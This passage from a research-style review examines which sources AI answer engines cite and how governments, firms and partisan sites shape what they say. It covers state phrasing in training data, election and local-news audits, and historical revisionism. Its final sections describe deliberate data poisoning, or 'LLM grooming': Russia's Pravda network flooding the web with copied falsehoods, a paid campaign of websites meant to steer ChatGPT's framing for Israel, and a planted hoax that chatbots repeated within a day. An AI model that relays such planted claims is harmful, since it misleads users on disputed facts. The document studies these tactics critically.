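The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3. For a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeated the tests of memorised phrases, Chinese and English prompts, and press freedom using models from 2026. Every new model still answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, less press freedom was associated with more favourable answers in the national language, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

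The new models also completed far more of the state phrases than the old ones did. Part of that increase may come from changes to the test. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the companion site, explains that the new scoring looks for the best match anywhere in a model's reply, because current models often add a preamble. The researchers rescored the old models the same way, but longer replies have more chances to match. Only the new models were instructed to continue the text directly. These changes complicate comparisons between generations more than comparisons between state and general phrases. The new models still completed the state phrases at least as often as the general ones.

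Among nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". DeepSeek is a Chinese company under Chinese regulation, so its model's answers may reflect direct control as well as training data. The American models are better evidence of influence through training data alone, since the Chinese government doesn't regulate their developers.

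The replication did not repeat the training experiment, so the causal evidence still comes only from the two Llama models. The amount of state text available for training may grow. Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been unintentional, but Wang (2026) reports in *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* that Beijing has launched a plan to produce and export high-quality training data.

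### Vaccination schedules

This mechanism is not specific to authoritarian governments. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, uses consistent wording, and writes in a language that has little other training text and few speakers in other countries. A health ministry in a small country could meet all these conditions, and its influence might well be welcome.

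The researchers tested this with childhood vaccination schedules from 59 countries. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive a particular dose. The official source deserves deference here because the health ministry sets the schedule. A parent in Japan who asks in Japanese probably needs Japan's schedule.

For doses where the country's schedule differed from that of the United States, the models gave parents the American age between 51% and 69% of the time. They gave the national answer more often when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in the country. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o gave it 8% of the time when that share was 60%, and almost 17% of the time when it was 98%. The local ministry's influence was therefore detectable but weak, and the problem for these parents was that the models gave too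 little weight to their own government's advice.

The rise from 8% to 17% may have occurred partly because exclusive languages made the country easier to identify, and not only because the ministry supplied more of the text. The questions didn't name a country, so a model had to infer it from the language. Japanese points to Japan much more clearly than German points to Germany, because a parent asking in German could be Austrian or Swiss.

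### What live search could change

None of the six studies tested live retrieval. Retrieved pages can override what a model learned in training. GPT-4o mini, for example, changed its answer on Crimea when given Wikipedia passages. An engine that finds good independent reporting might correct much of the lean that Waight and colleagues measured.

Search might also reinforce the effect of training. A search in Chinese could return some of the copied passages that were in the training data, spread over several unofficial sites, and repetition in retrieved documents can by itself sway a model. A model that has learned an official phrase could also use it as a search term. These are inferences, although GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examines answers that draw on Kremlin-aligned sites. An auditor could separate the two effects by asking an engine the same questions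 in both languages, with search on and then off. The auditor would also need to check the retrieved text for copied passages, as well as record the web addresses.

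## What commercial engines cite about councils, companies and news

In October 2026, the AI-visibility company Searchable released a test of what five assistants cite when people ask about British towns. Waugh reports that it put 20 questions about each of 100 towns and cities to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. The test used 30,000 prompts in total, so Searchable probably put each question to each assistant three times. The answers contained 244,725 citations, about eight per prompt.

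ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for 0.9%. Police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers about crime. Searchable has a commercial reason to publicise such figures, because local publishers that think ChatGPT ignores them are potential customers.

The 0.9% is also hard to reconcile with the same research's finding that ChatGPT's citation rate is 21.2% for local papers and 18.8% for national ones. The two figures for local papers must measure different things. Perhaps the 0.9% is how often local news was the main source for a question, while the 21.2% includes local papers wherever they appear. An answer with five links to the council and one to the local paper would then count as "council" in the first tally but still add to the local papers' total in the second. Alternatively, the 81.3% and the 0.9% may cover only questions about council business,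 which Waugh is discussing when he gives them. On either reading, ChatGPT cites local papers in more than 1% of answers.

Wales Online, in 18th place, was the only local title among ChatGPT's 20 most-cited news sources. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT neglects local papers, because each town supplied just 1% of the questions. A local paper cited in every answer about its town would still appear in only 1% of all answers, and would rank below a national paper that appeared in 2%. Wales Online probably made the list because it covers many towns.

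### Routine questions and disputed ones

Searchable's questions covered crime, planning, housing, roads, council decisions, sport, local events and where to find local news. Much of what people want to know about these subjects is not in dispute. The council decides when to close a road, for example, so its website is the obvious place to find the date. But if a resident asks why the council approved a development that the neighbours opposed, the council is a party to the dispute. The published totals don't separate disputed questions from undisputed ones.

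Even seemingly routine information, such as crime figures, has been disputed. *Crime-recording: Making the Victim Count*, a 2014 report by the inspectorate that oversees police forces in England and Wales, estimated that forces were failing to record 19% of the crimes reported to them. Recording has improved since then, but at the time an engine that took a town's crime figures from the police would have relied on the organisation whose counting was in question. The inspectorate was also an official source, so a preference for official sources would not have determined which account the reader got.

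In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) allow a cleaner comparison by putting routine and disputed questions about American elections to the same six models, with web search switched on. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 routine questions, on matters such as postal voting and identification, and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims, for example about non-citizens voting. They asked every question in English and Spanish.

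On the routine questions, government sites received 60% of citations and civic non-profits 25%. On the disputed claims, the models cited news media much more, at 40% of citations. The government share for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 95% to 66% in English and 69% in Spanish. A high share of official citations on everyday local questions therefore doesn't reliably predict what an engine will cite on disputed claims.

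The comparison doesn't show how engines treat an official account that is wrong. Fact-checkers had already rebutted many of the claims at length, and the models refuted them in 91% of their English answers. An article debunking a rumour about voting machines often quotes the officials who run the machines, so an engine that cites a newspaper instead of a state website may still be giving the reader the officials' account.

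The models were less firm on vaguer concerns. When asked about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's completed ballots) in North Carolina, five of the six failed to refute the concern. The researchers suggest that the media find such claims harder to debunk, which leaves models with less to draw on. But some hesitation may have been reasonable, because in 2019 North Carolina's election board ordered a new congressional election after hearing evidence of an illegal operation to collect absentee ballots.

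The same study also shows how little a citation share can reveal about an answer:

| Routine voting questions | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Total citations | 867 | 2,648 |
| Government share | 95% | 38% |
| Government citations (approximate) | 820 | 1,000 |
| Accurate and complete answers in English | 89% | 84% |

Government pages made up a much smaller share of Gemini's citations than of GPT-5.5's, less than half as large, but Gemini included more links to them because it cited three times as many sources. Despite this difference, the two models were the most accurate of the six. Gemini's many citations also lowered the government share for all six models combined to 60%, compared with about 68% for the other five.

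### Too few official sources

On some questions, engines may cite official sources too rarely. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search on voters' questions in three states in early 2026. State and local governments received 41.5% of the 3,481 links, but ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of its answers. It did so in 88.2% of answers about where to vote, presumably because it couldn't match a voter's address to a polling place and referred people to the state's lookup tool instead.

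Questions about who was running for office also have an official answer, since the state publishes the list of candidates. ChatGPT instead relied heavily on Wikipedia, linking to it more than five times in the average answer about a governor's race. Of those answers, 88.9% left out at least one declared candidate. States United wants engines to send voters to official sites more often, because the office that publishes a deadline also administers it. That role is a good reason to trust the office on deadlines, but not on whether it miscounted the votes.

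Official pages can also be out of date. All six models in the study by de la Fuente and colleagues wrongly stated, in at least one language, that Pennsylvania could reject a postal ballot just because the voter had left out the date or written the wrong one. A court had ruled this out in 2025. The researchers advise election offices to look for outdated pages and PDFs still online, since an engine may treat them as current.

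### Audits of broader questions

Official sources are less prominent in some audits that cover a wider range of subjects. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analysed 366,087 citations from conversations in which real users compared 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. Most questions were about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment. News sites received 9% of citations and social media 10%. The other four-fifths went to all other kinds of site, including official ones, but Yang's analysis concentrates on news.

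Yang also summarises an earlier audit by Li and Sinnamon, who asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity 48 questions of public interest. The engines cited mainly American commercial and news sites, and very little from governments or universities. The audit dates from 2024, so its results may reflect how engines searched then as well as the choice of questions.

Comparisons with ordinary search don't suggest that adding AI has given official sources a general advantage. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI products cited government and educational sites less often than its ordinary search did. They also found that AI Overviews appeared for 93.8% of political queries, and that the AI products relied on less credible sources for sensitive questions. The AI Overviews took a stance in 33.4% of their responses, compared with 5.6% for Gemini, a difference that counting citations would not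 show.

AI answer engines seem to cite state-controlled media about as often as search engines link to them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared the sources cited in AI answers with the links in ordinary search results, and found state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates in both.

The share of citations that go to official sources in these audits ranges from very little to 95%. The subject of the questions probably explains much of that range, although GPT-5.5 and Gemini also differed widely on identical questions. A uniform preference for official sources across engines and subjects would not produce so wide a range.

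### Companies' own websites

Engines don't seem to favour companies' own pages in the way they sometimes favour a council's. Chen and colleagues found that AI search favoured independent coverage over both brands' websites and social media. They call this coverage "earned" media, a marketing term that includes reviews and news articles.

The study covers brands and marketing, where someone choosing headphones has an obvious reason to prefer a reviewer to the manufacturer. Someone asking whether a factory polluted a river needs independent coverage just as much but may not find any. Popular headphones have hundreds of reviews, whereas a small chemical spill might have one local news story, a regulator's file and a statement from the company. An engine that favours earned media just as strongly could still end up relying on the company's statement.

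Independent coverage can also carry a company's message. Chen and colleagues advise marketers to "dominate earned media" so that AI systems treat their brand as an authority. A company that succeeds will get its account into trade magazines and reviews, where an audit would count it as independent. Chen and colleagues also warn that engines have a "big brand bias", which smaller firms must overcome.

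Sites owned by the companies that run the engines may also have an advantage. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI products cited Google-owned sites significantly more often than its ordinary search did. In the election study, on questions involving disputed claims, YouTube received 77% of Gemini's citations to social media. Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, received 99% of those from Meta's Muse Spark. Most videos and posts on these sites come from other people, so citing them is not the same as citing Google or Meta. The pattern may also be due more to access than to favouritism, since Facebook and Instagram opt out of Gemini's use of their pages.

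### Chevron in Ecuador

In a dispute with a company, official accounts may contradict one another. Texaco drilled for oil in Ecuador's Amazon from the 1960s and ran the operation until 1990, in a consortium with the state oil company. Residents, including Indigenous communities, accused it of dumping toxic waste, and Chevron took over the dispute when it bought Texaco in 2001. Chevron says that Texaco cleaned up its share of the sites in the 1990s, that the government then released it from further claims, and that the state company is responsible for the remaining pollution.

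Courts and a tribunal have since reached very different conclusions:

| Year | Body | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Provincial court in Lago Agrio, Ecuador | Held Chevron liable for the pollution and ordered it to pay billions of dollars |
| 2013 | Ecuador's National Court of Justice | Upheld the liability and set the damages at about $9.5 billion |
| 2014 | US federal court in New York | Found that the residents' lawyers had won the Ecuadorian judgment through fraud and bribery |
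| 2018 | Ecuador's Constitutional Court | Rejected Chevron's challenge to the judgment |
| 2018 | International arbitration tribunal in The Hague | Found the judgment fraudulent and held that Ecuador had breached its obligations to Chevron |

Ecuador's highest courts held Chevron liable for polluting the Amazon, but a US court and an international tribunal found the judgment against the company fraudulent. An engine could accurately report either finding and link to an official ruling, though reporting only one would mislead readers.

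The rulings also address different questions. Lewis Kaplan, the New York judge, wrote that his case was not about what had happened in the region or who was responsible for it. Proof that lawyers corrupted a trial does not show that the soil is clean. A good answer would treat the pollution, the responsibility for it and the conduct of the trial as separate matters.

Ecuador's government has not been consistent either. It signed Texaco's release in 1998, but 15 years later President Rafael Correa was campaigning publicly against Chevron. The government also had a stake in blaming Texaco, because it owned the other oil company involved. If an auditor put all of these in one "official" category, two contradictory answers could both score 100% for official sources. The auditor would need to record which claim each source supported and what interest its publisher had in the outcome.

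An engine that relied on the New York ruling's finding of fraud by the residents' lawyers might also discount the residents' own testimony, because much of it was part of the Ecuadorian trial.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

Some partisan sites pose as local news, so an engine that cites news coverage instead of either party's account may still be citing a partisan source. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard put election prompts to seven chatbots and found that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited a partisan site posing as local news. Only one answer labelled such a site as partisan. The text of 13 answers (7.7%) named a partisan site and no other source.

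The rate ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok. If the 168 answers were split evenly, each chatbot gave only 24, so those rates would represent 17 answers for ChatGPT and seven for Grok. Because the prompts involved 12 partisan sites that NewsGuard had already identified, the 48.2% rate is probably higher than voters would encounter in ordinary use. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

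Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The gap may not reflect political bias in the models, because the left-leaning networks published much more during the period. In Alaska, American Independent Media was behind *The Alaska Independent*, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind *The Alaska Navigator*. Someone auditing citations by site name could count both as local journalism, and would then record an improvement if an engine cited them instead of a government page.

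One person without an institution's reputation can also reach a large share of answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a *Washington Post* test involving the Ballot Brief, an election guide that one man built with AI. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used established voter guides from non-profits, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. The answers may have cited official pages too, but any strong preference for official sources evidently did not keep the Ballot Brief out.

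When engines cite established news, they may favour a few publishers. In Yang's data, 20 outlets received 67.3% of OpenAI's news citations, and Reuters alone received 22.8%. Most of the top ten outlets belong to publishers that had announced partnerships with OpenAI. Such agreements could affect which pages a model can use, but Yang's study was not designed to find the cause of this concentration. *Revealed*, by the British think tank IPPR, reports that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and *Marie Claire* than on the BBC, which suggests that public standing alone does not determine what ChatGPT cites.

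### Newspapers depend on officials too

Even well-established newspapers get much of their information from officials. In *Reporters and Officials* (1973), Leon Sigal counted the sources of front-page stories in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from 1949 to 1969. US government officials and agencies made up nearly half, and adding foreign and local officials brought the share to more than three-quarters. Most of the information came through routine channels such as press releases, press conferences and official proceedings.

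Stuart Hall and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study of how the British press covered mugging. Journalists work to deadlines and have to appear impartial, so they turn first to people whose position makes them credible, such as police officers, judges and ministers. The book calls these people "primary definers" because their first description of a problem sets the terms for later debate. For example, if the police announce a wave of muggings, a critic who says it is smaller than they claim still accepts that there is one.

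The sociologist Philip Schlesinger objected in 1990 that this theory overstates how united officials are. They often compete with one another to define an issue, and outsiders sometimes win. The Chevron case fits his objection, since a journalist who wanted an official definition of that dispute could choose among several.

W. Lance Bennett's "indexing" theory, also from 1990, allows for more disagreement among officials. Bennett argued that journalists match the range of opinions in the news to the range in mainstream government debate. His main case was *The New York Times*'s coverage of US funding for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, in which critical opinion broadly followed opposition in Congress. If he is right, an engine that relies on newspapers will pick up dissent when politicians disagree, but may miss it when they are united. The villagers displaced by the reservoir would get more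 coverage once an opposition politician took up their case.

More recent British research found a similar dependence on prepared material. In *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (2008), Lewis, Williams and Franklin traced the origins of stories in national newspapers and found that about 60% came wholly or mainly from press releases or news agency copy. Those press releases came from businesses as well as public bodies, so this dependence can help a company's account too.

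This makes it harder to interpret the difference between an engine that cites councils and one that cites newspapers. Suppose one engine gives 80% of its citations to government pages and 20% to newspapers, while another does the reverse. If three-quarters of the newspapers' information came from officials, as in Sigal's sample, officials would be the original source of 95% of the first engine's information and 80% of the second's, a gap of 15 points compared with 60 in citations.

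That calculation treats a newspaper's report of an official claim as equivalent to the claim itself, which is unfair to good reporters. They can write "the council said" instead of stating the claim as fact, look for an objector, and mention questions that the council refused to answer. An engine that goes directly to the council's page loses all of that. Researchers could measure the loss by counting how many of the objectors' points appear in ChatGPT's answers and in local papers' reports on disputed planning decisions in Searchable's 100 towns.

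## Disputed history and state propaganda

A government may reject historians' main conclusions about an event even when the evidence for them is extensive. Some of these disputes can be used to test whether an answer engine repeats an official account that the evidence contradicts. Two of the best known concern the Armenian genocide and Japan's wartime "comfort women".

### The official positions and the historical record

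From 1915, the party ruling the Ottoman Empire deported most of Anatolia's Armenians towards the Syrian desert. Soldiers and irregular bands killed many of them, and many more died of hunger and disease. Estimates of the dead range from about 600,000 to 1.5 million. Armenia and most historians who study these events call them genocide. Turkey accepts that many Armenians died, but calls the deportations a wartime relocation in response to an Armenian revolt and denies any intent to destroy a people. The historian Ronald Grigor Suny, quoted in doc.surf's *Armenian genocide denial*, sums up the denialist argument as "There was no genocide, and the Armenians were to blame for it."

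Not every official source supports Turkey's account. In 1919 an Ottoman court-martial sentenced the party's leaders to death in their absence, partly for the massacres, and in 2021 the US president recognised the genocide.

"Comfort women" is a euphemism for the women whom Japan's military held in brothels before and during the Second World War. Many came from Korea, then a Japanese colony. In 1993 Japan's government acknowledged that the military was involved in running the brothels and that recruiters often took women against their will. But it has maintained that "sex slaves" is an inaccurate term, that agreements with South Korea have settled the matter, and that its records don't confirm that officials abducted women. South Korean law describes the women as forcibly mobilised.

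The historical record contradicts parts of Japan's position more clearly than others. In 1992 the historian Yoshimi Yoshiaki published army documents showing that the military had set up brothels and supervised recruitment. Brokers deceived or bought many of the Korean women, which most historians regard as coercion. In the Dutch East Indies, soldiers took women from internment camps, and a Dutch military court convicted several Japanese officers for it in 1948. Estimates of the total number of women range from about 20,000 to 200,000 or more. A good answer would separate what the documents establish from the uncertain numbers and the dispute over terms.

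### Audits of the two cases

There is very little evidence on how AI answer engines describe the Armenian genocide. *Echoes of Power* (Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela, 2025) put 50 geopolitical questions in English to the free versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek in early 2025. Both models' answers held the Ottoman government responsible for the genocide, but neither model comes from a country that is a party to this dispute. DeepSeek refused to answer six of the 50 questions, including whether Taiwan belongs to China, so its answer contradicting Turkey doesn't show that it would contradict Beijing.

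There is a little more on the "comfort women". Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked five models about four East Asian disputes in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. They used four formats: an open question, a request to judge as a historian, a true-or-false statement and a choice between two countries. People then classified each answer by the country whose position it supported. For Bllossom 8B, a Korean model, and Qwen1.5 7B, a Chinese one, the answers about the "comfort women" were:

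| Language of the question | Supported Korea | Supported Japan | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Korean | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Chinese | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Japanese | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The models evidently didn't always give readers their own country's account. Questions in Korean produced three answers on Japan's side, while those in English produced none. Kim and Kim describe the Korean model as consistently supporting Korea on this issue, but it took Japan's side in three of the 12 answers that chose a side. Each cell in the table comes from only eight answers by small, old models, so the differences between languages could easily be due to chance.

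A more basic problem is that the scoring treats the dispute as a choice between two national perspectives and counts neither as correct. That suits a question about sovereignty over an island better than one about whether Japan's army ran brothels, since the Japanese government itself accepts that it did.

No published audit appears to have tested live retrieval on either subject, so how engines use Turkish or Japanese government pages there is unknown. An audit could use the method of *Same question, different history* (2026), which examines 21 disputes over who deserves credit for an achievement, such as the invention of printing with movable type. It asks 11 models about each dispute in 12 languages, including some that no claimant speaks. In the Armenian case, comparing answers in Turkish and Armenian with answers in Portuguese would help separate the influence of each side's texts from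 a general effect of changing the language.

### Omission is more common than denial

Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, ran a much larger test using HistoricalMisinfo, their dataset of 500 events from 45 countries and regions. Each event has a factual summary based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist one promoted by a government or political movement. For example, in the factual version of the 1957 Kyshtym disaster, a tank of nuclear waste exploded and contaminated villages in the Urals. In the revisionist version, Soviet officials either said nothing or called it a small industrial accident.

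The researchers turned every event into 11 requests, such as a plain question, a textbook chapter and a museum label. Five models answered without searching the web, and three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual summary. In a second round, the requests pushed for the revisionist version, for instance by asking the model to defend a country against "false accusations". The table shows the share of answers that the judges did not consider factual:

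| Model | Neutral request | Revisionist request |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The models almost never endorsed the revisionist version when asked neutrally. Full endorsements made up 0.8% of GPT-4.1 mini's non-factual answers, or very roughly one in 1,000 of all its answers, and 4.2% of Mistral 7B's, or very roughly one in 75 of all its answers. For most of the models, the most common fault was softening or leaving out the worst facts, for example by calling a state-made famine "agricultural difficulties" or a genocide "population displacement". Grok 3 mini's was false balance.

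Short and ceremonial formats, such as social media posts, museum labels and speeches, had some of the highest rates of non-factual answers, while fact checks and textbook chapters had some of the lowest. If that carries over to answer engines, a short summary above search results is more likely than a long chatbot answer to omit an atrocity.

The second column is less alarming than it looks, because a model that writes the Turkish or Japanese government's case on request is following instructions and does not necessarily accept the case as true. A student preparing for a debate, for example, may legitimately ask for it. Still, few of the answers corrected the record, and people can publish such text on websites where an engine may later find it.

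HistoricalMisinfo doesn't cover Turkey, which Ortu and colleagues left out because other events already represented genocide denial. It includes 50 events for Japan, with a non-factual rate of 15.6% across all requests and models, but that rate doesn't measure deference to Japan's government. In the paper's example from Japan, on the whitewashing of school textbooks, the revisionist account comes from nationalist groups.

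The differences between countries probably depend on how much has been written about them. The rate was 11.4% for Germany and 38.4% for Guinea, each of which has 50 events. The researchers suggest that Nazi crimes are extensively documented and there is a strong international consensus about them, whereas English-language sources on some other countries are scarce. No historians helped build the dataset, and most of its sources are in English or from Western scholarship, so the answer key may be least reliable for the countries where the models did worst.

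### Wartime atrocities in Ukraine

In *High-Risk Memories?*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) tested products that people were using, although the data are from September 2023. They asked ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat the same 74 questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian about atrocities in Ukraine during the Second World War, and compared the 666 answers with accounts by Western and Ukrainian historians. The best combination of product and language fully agreed with the historians only about half the time.

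The results varied by language, but in no consistent direction. Bard's answers in Russian were wrong almost twice as often as those in English or Ukrainian, while Bing Chat did badly in Ukrainian and seemed unable to interpret terms such as "Banderites", the followers of the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera. Answers about well-known events like the Babyn Yar massacre were usually accurate, unlike those about lesser-known pogroms.

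Bing Chat and ChatGPT did comparatively well in Russian on Ukrainian nationalists' violence against Poles. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that Russian-language documents may cover it more accurately. The Kremlin uses the history of these nationalist groups to demonise Ukrainians today, so it has a motive to publicise their crimes. A government can have a strong interest in publicising true history, so an engine that discarded everything from that government would lose accurate material.

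### False stories from Russia, China and Iran

Engines can draw on decades of scholarship about the Second World War, but perhaps only a few days of reporting about a story that a state has just invented. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested engines on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them. They asked two questions in English about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

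They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. An answer counted as a debunk if it corrected the false premise at the start, accurately analysed the claim or its sources, and reached the right conclusion. Answers that did none of these were complete failures, and the rest were "muddled".

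The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average, and all six did so for the monastery. They also failed to challenge false stories less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results debunked most of the stories overall, but they failed to challenge them more often than ordinary search results did, and they varied by company:

| AI summaries | How often they appeared | Result |
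|---|---|---|
| Google | 27 of 30 questions | Debunked most of the time |
| DuckDuckGo | Between Google and Bing | Between Google and Bing |
| Bing | Under half of the questions | Failed to debunk most of the time |

NPR graded the search engines leniently. A page of results failed only if every relevant link uncritically repeated the falsehood, so a page with nine false links and one accurate one would pass, even though readers might click on a false one. This leniency makes the chatbots' better result more impressive and the summaries' worse result less damning.

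Some of the chatbots' muddled answers could also mislead a hurried reader. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a fake video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI warned that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

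Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The test indeed measures only how engines respond to false stories, not how often users encounter them. A year earlier, NewsGuard had found that chatbots' rate of spreading false claims doubled in a year, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). During that year, developers had given chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. The two tests used different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how much chatbots have improved since. But web access alone evidently doesn't protect against false stories, because a search can find the falsehood as well as the correction.

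Counting citations alone can overstate the problem. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found state-aligned propaganda sources in 57% of answers about global conflicts. Some of those answers may have cited the propaganda to rebut it. In NPR's test, however, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded. The sources may have caused these failures, or the hardest questions may have had few good sources.

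### Do engines discount some states and trust others?

The chatbots' success suggests that they don't defer to states in general. ChatGPT, for example, treated official backing as a reason for doubt when it warned that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. Official backing counted in a claim's favour in the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, but the government agencies were fictional, so they had no reputation that could count against them.

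NPR's test can't show whether chatbots would be equally sceptical of other governments, because all 15 stories came from US rivals or those rivals' allies. NewsGuard had also fact-checked every story, so the chatbots may have been following its corrections rather than judging the source. A fairer test would include false claims by American, British and Israeli officials with a similar number of published rebuttals. It could also attribute the same invented claim to different foreign ministries, with no rebuttals available.

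The language of the question may matter as well. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, collected 800 answers about the Iran war and antisemitism from four chatbots. The answers in Persian were less critical of the Iranian government's antisemitism than those in English.

Chatbots can also be much less sceptical of Chinese state media when a claim is harder to check. In August 2026, an audit for the Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Japan's Vulnerability to Information Operations in the AI Era* (2026) tested nine models on 15 issues in Japan-China relations. The models had to answer yes or no, explain the answer and list their sources. *AIの回答は、中国と日本の主張のどちらを根拠にしているのか* ("Do AI answers rest on China's claims or Japan's?") (Furuta, 2026) reports that 16.8% of answers in Japanese, 21.6% in English and 33.8% in Chinese matched the Chinese government's position.

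One question asked in English whether Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government's view of history showed a revival of militarism, and 62.2% of the answers were yes. The most-cited sources included Xinhua, CGTN and the *People's Daily*, all Chinese state media, and only 2.2% of the answers cited a Japanese government website. With nine models answering ten times each, those percentages would be 56 and two of 90 answers.

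The 62.2% comes from a single question and is almost three times the English average. It isn't an error rate, since whether a government's attitude is "militarist" is a matter of judgement, and people outside China may hold the same view. No fact-check could settle this question the way one had settled who shelled the monastery. China had published plenty on the subject in English, and whatever Japan had published seldom appeared. A tendency to use official sources would have favoured the government that published more on the exact question.

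China makes the opposite complaint. Feng's *Beijing condemns Tokyo's use of AI to whitewash war crimes* (2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that in October 2026 China's foreign ministry accused Japan's right wing of poisoning AI data to whitewash the war. *Japan's use of AI to distort history demands global vigilance* (People's Daily, 2026) gives examples from Japanese-language answers, such as calling the Nanjing Massacre "the fall of Nanjing". The newspaper also objects that AI systems often draw on Japan's National Archives. These accusations come from a party to the dispute, and the softened wording could also come from ordinary Japanese texts that nobody planted.

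### Russia's Pravda network

Some governments try to influence answers on purpose, whereas the influence through training data that Waight and colleagues measured may be unintentional. The best-known case is the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin websites run from Moscow. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media, officials and influencers. Hardly anyone reads the sites (The Decoder gives fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of them), which is one reason to suspect that they are intended for crawlers and chatbots.

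In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the pro-Russian Pravda network 33% of the time. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic of publishing falsehoods in bulk so that models learn them in training or find them in a search.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both the figure and the explanation. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four did both.

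They attribute most of these citations to data voids, subjects with little reliable information. All 34 came from ten narrow questions about details that mainstream media had barely covered. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced 96 answers and no Pravda citations. If the network had deeply influenced the models, its sites would probably have appeared in those answers too.

Copilot gave nearly all the answers that cited Pravda sites, but Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, so an auditor who counted only links would have blamed the wrong product. Copilot's citations were still a problem. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without supporting its claim, about a third presented the claim as one of several "conflicting reports", which is false balance when the claim is invented.

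Three broad questions are a weak basis for ruling out grooming, which is compatible with the data-void explanation. A state can create a data void by inventing a secret laboratory that no journalist has written about, then fill it with hundreds of copies of the story. The lack of other coverage then explains why the engine cites the site, but the state is still responsible for the story. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create some voids artificially. Their evidence does count against the fear that volume alone can overturn a model's answers about well-covered events.

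One person can fill an information void without a large network. Furuta describes a test by the BBC journalist Thomas Germain, who published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Nobody had written anything to contradict it, and within 24 hours ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating it as fact.

### Websites written for chatbots on Israel's behalf

Democracies also pay for this kind of work. In September 2025, Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered in the United States as a foreign agent for Israel. According to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025), the $6 million contract came through the public relations company Havas and ran to the end of the year. Responsible Statecraft quotes the contract's promise of "websites and content to deliver GPT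 framing results on GPT conversations".

The wording is clumsy, but Parscale confirmed in the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* that he was using the sites to influence search results and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He defended the work as transparent. The contract, filed with the US Justice Department, also ties the firm's evaluation to "sentiment movement" in its audience.

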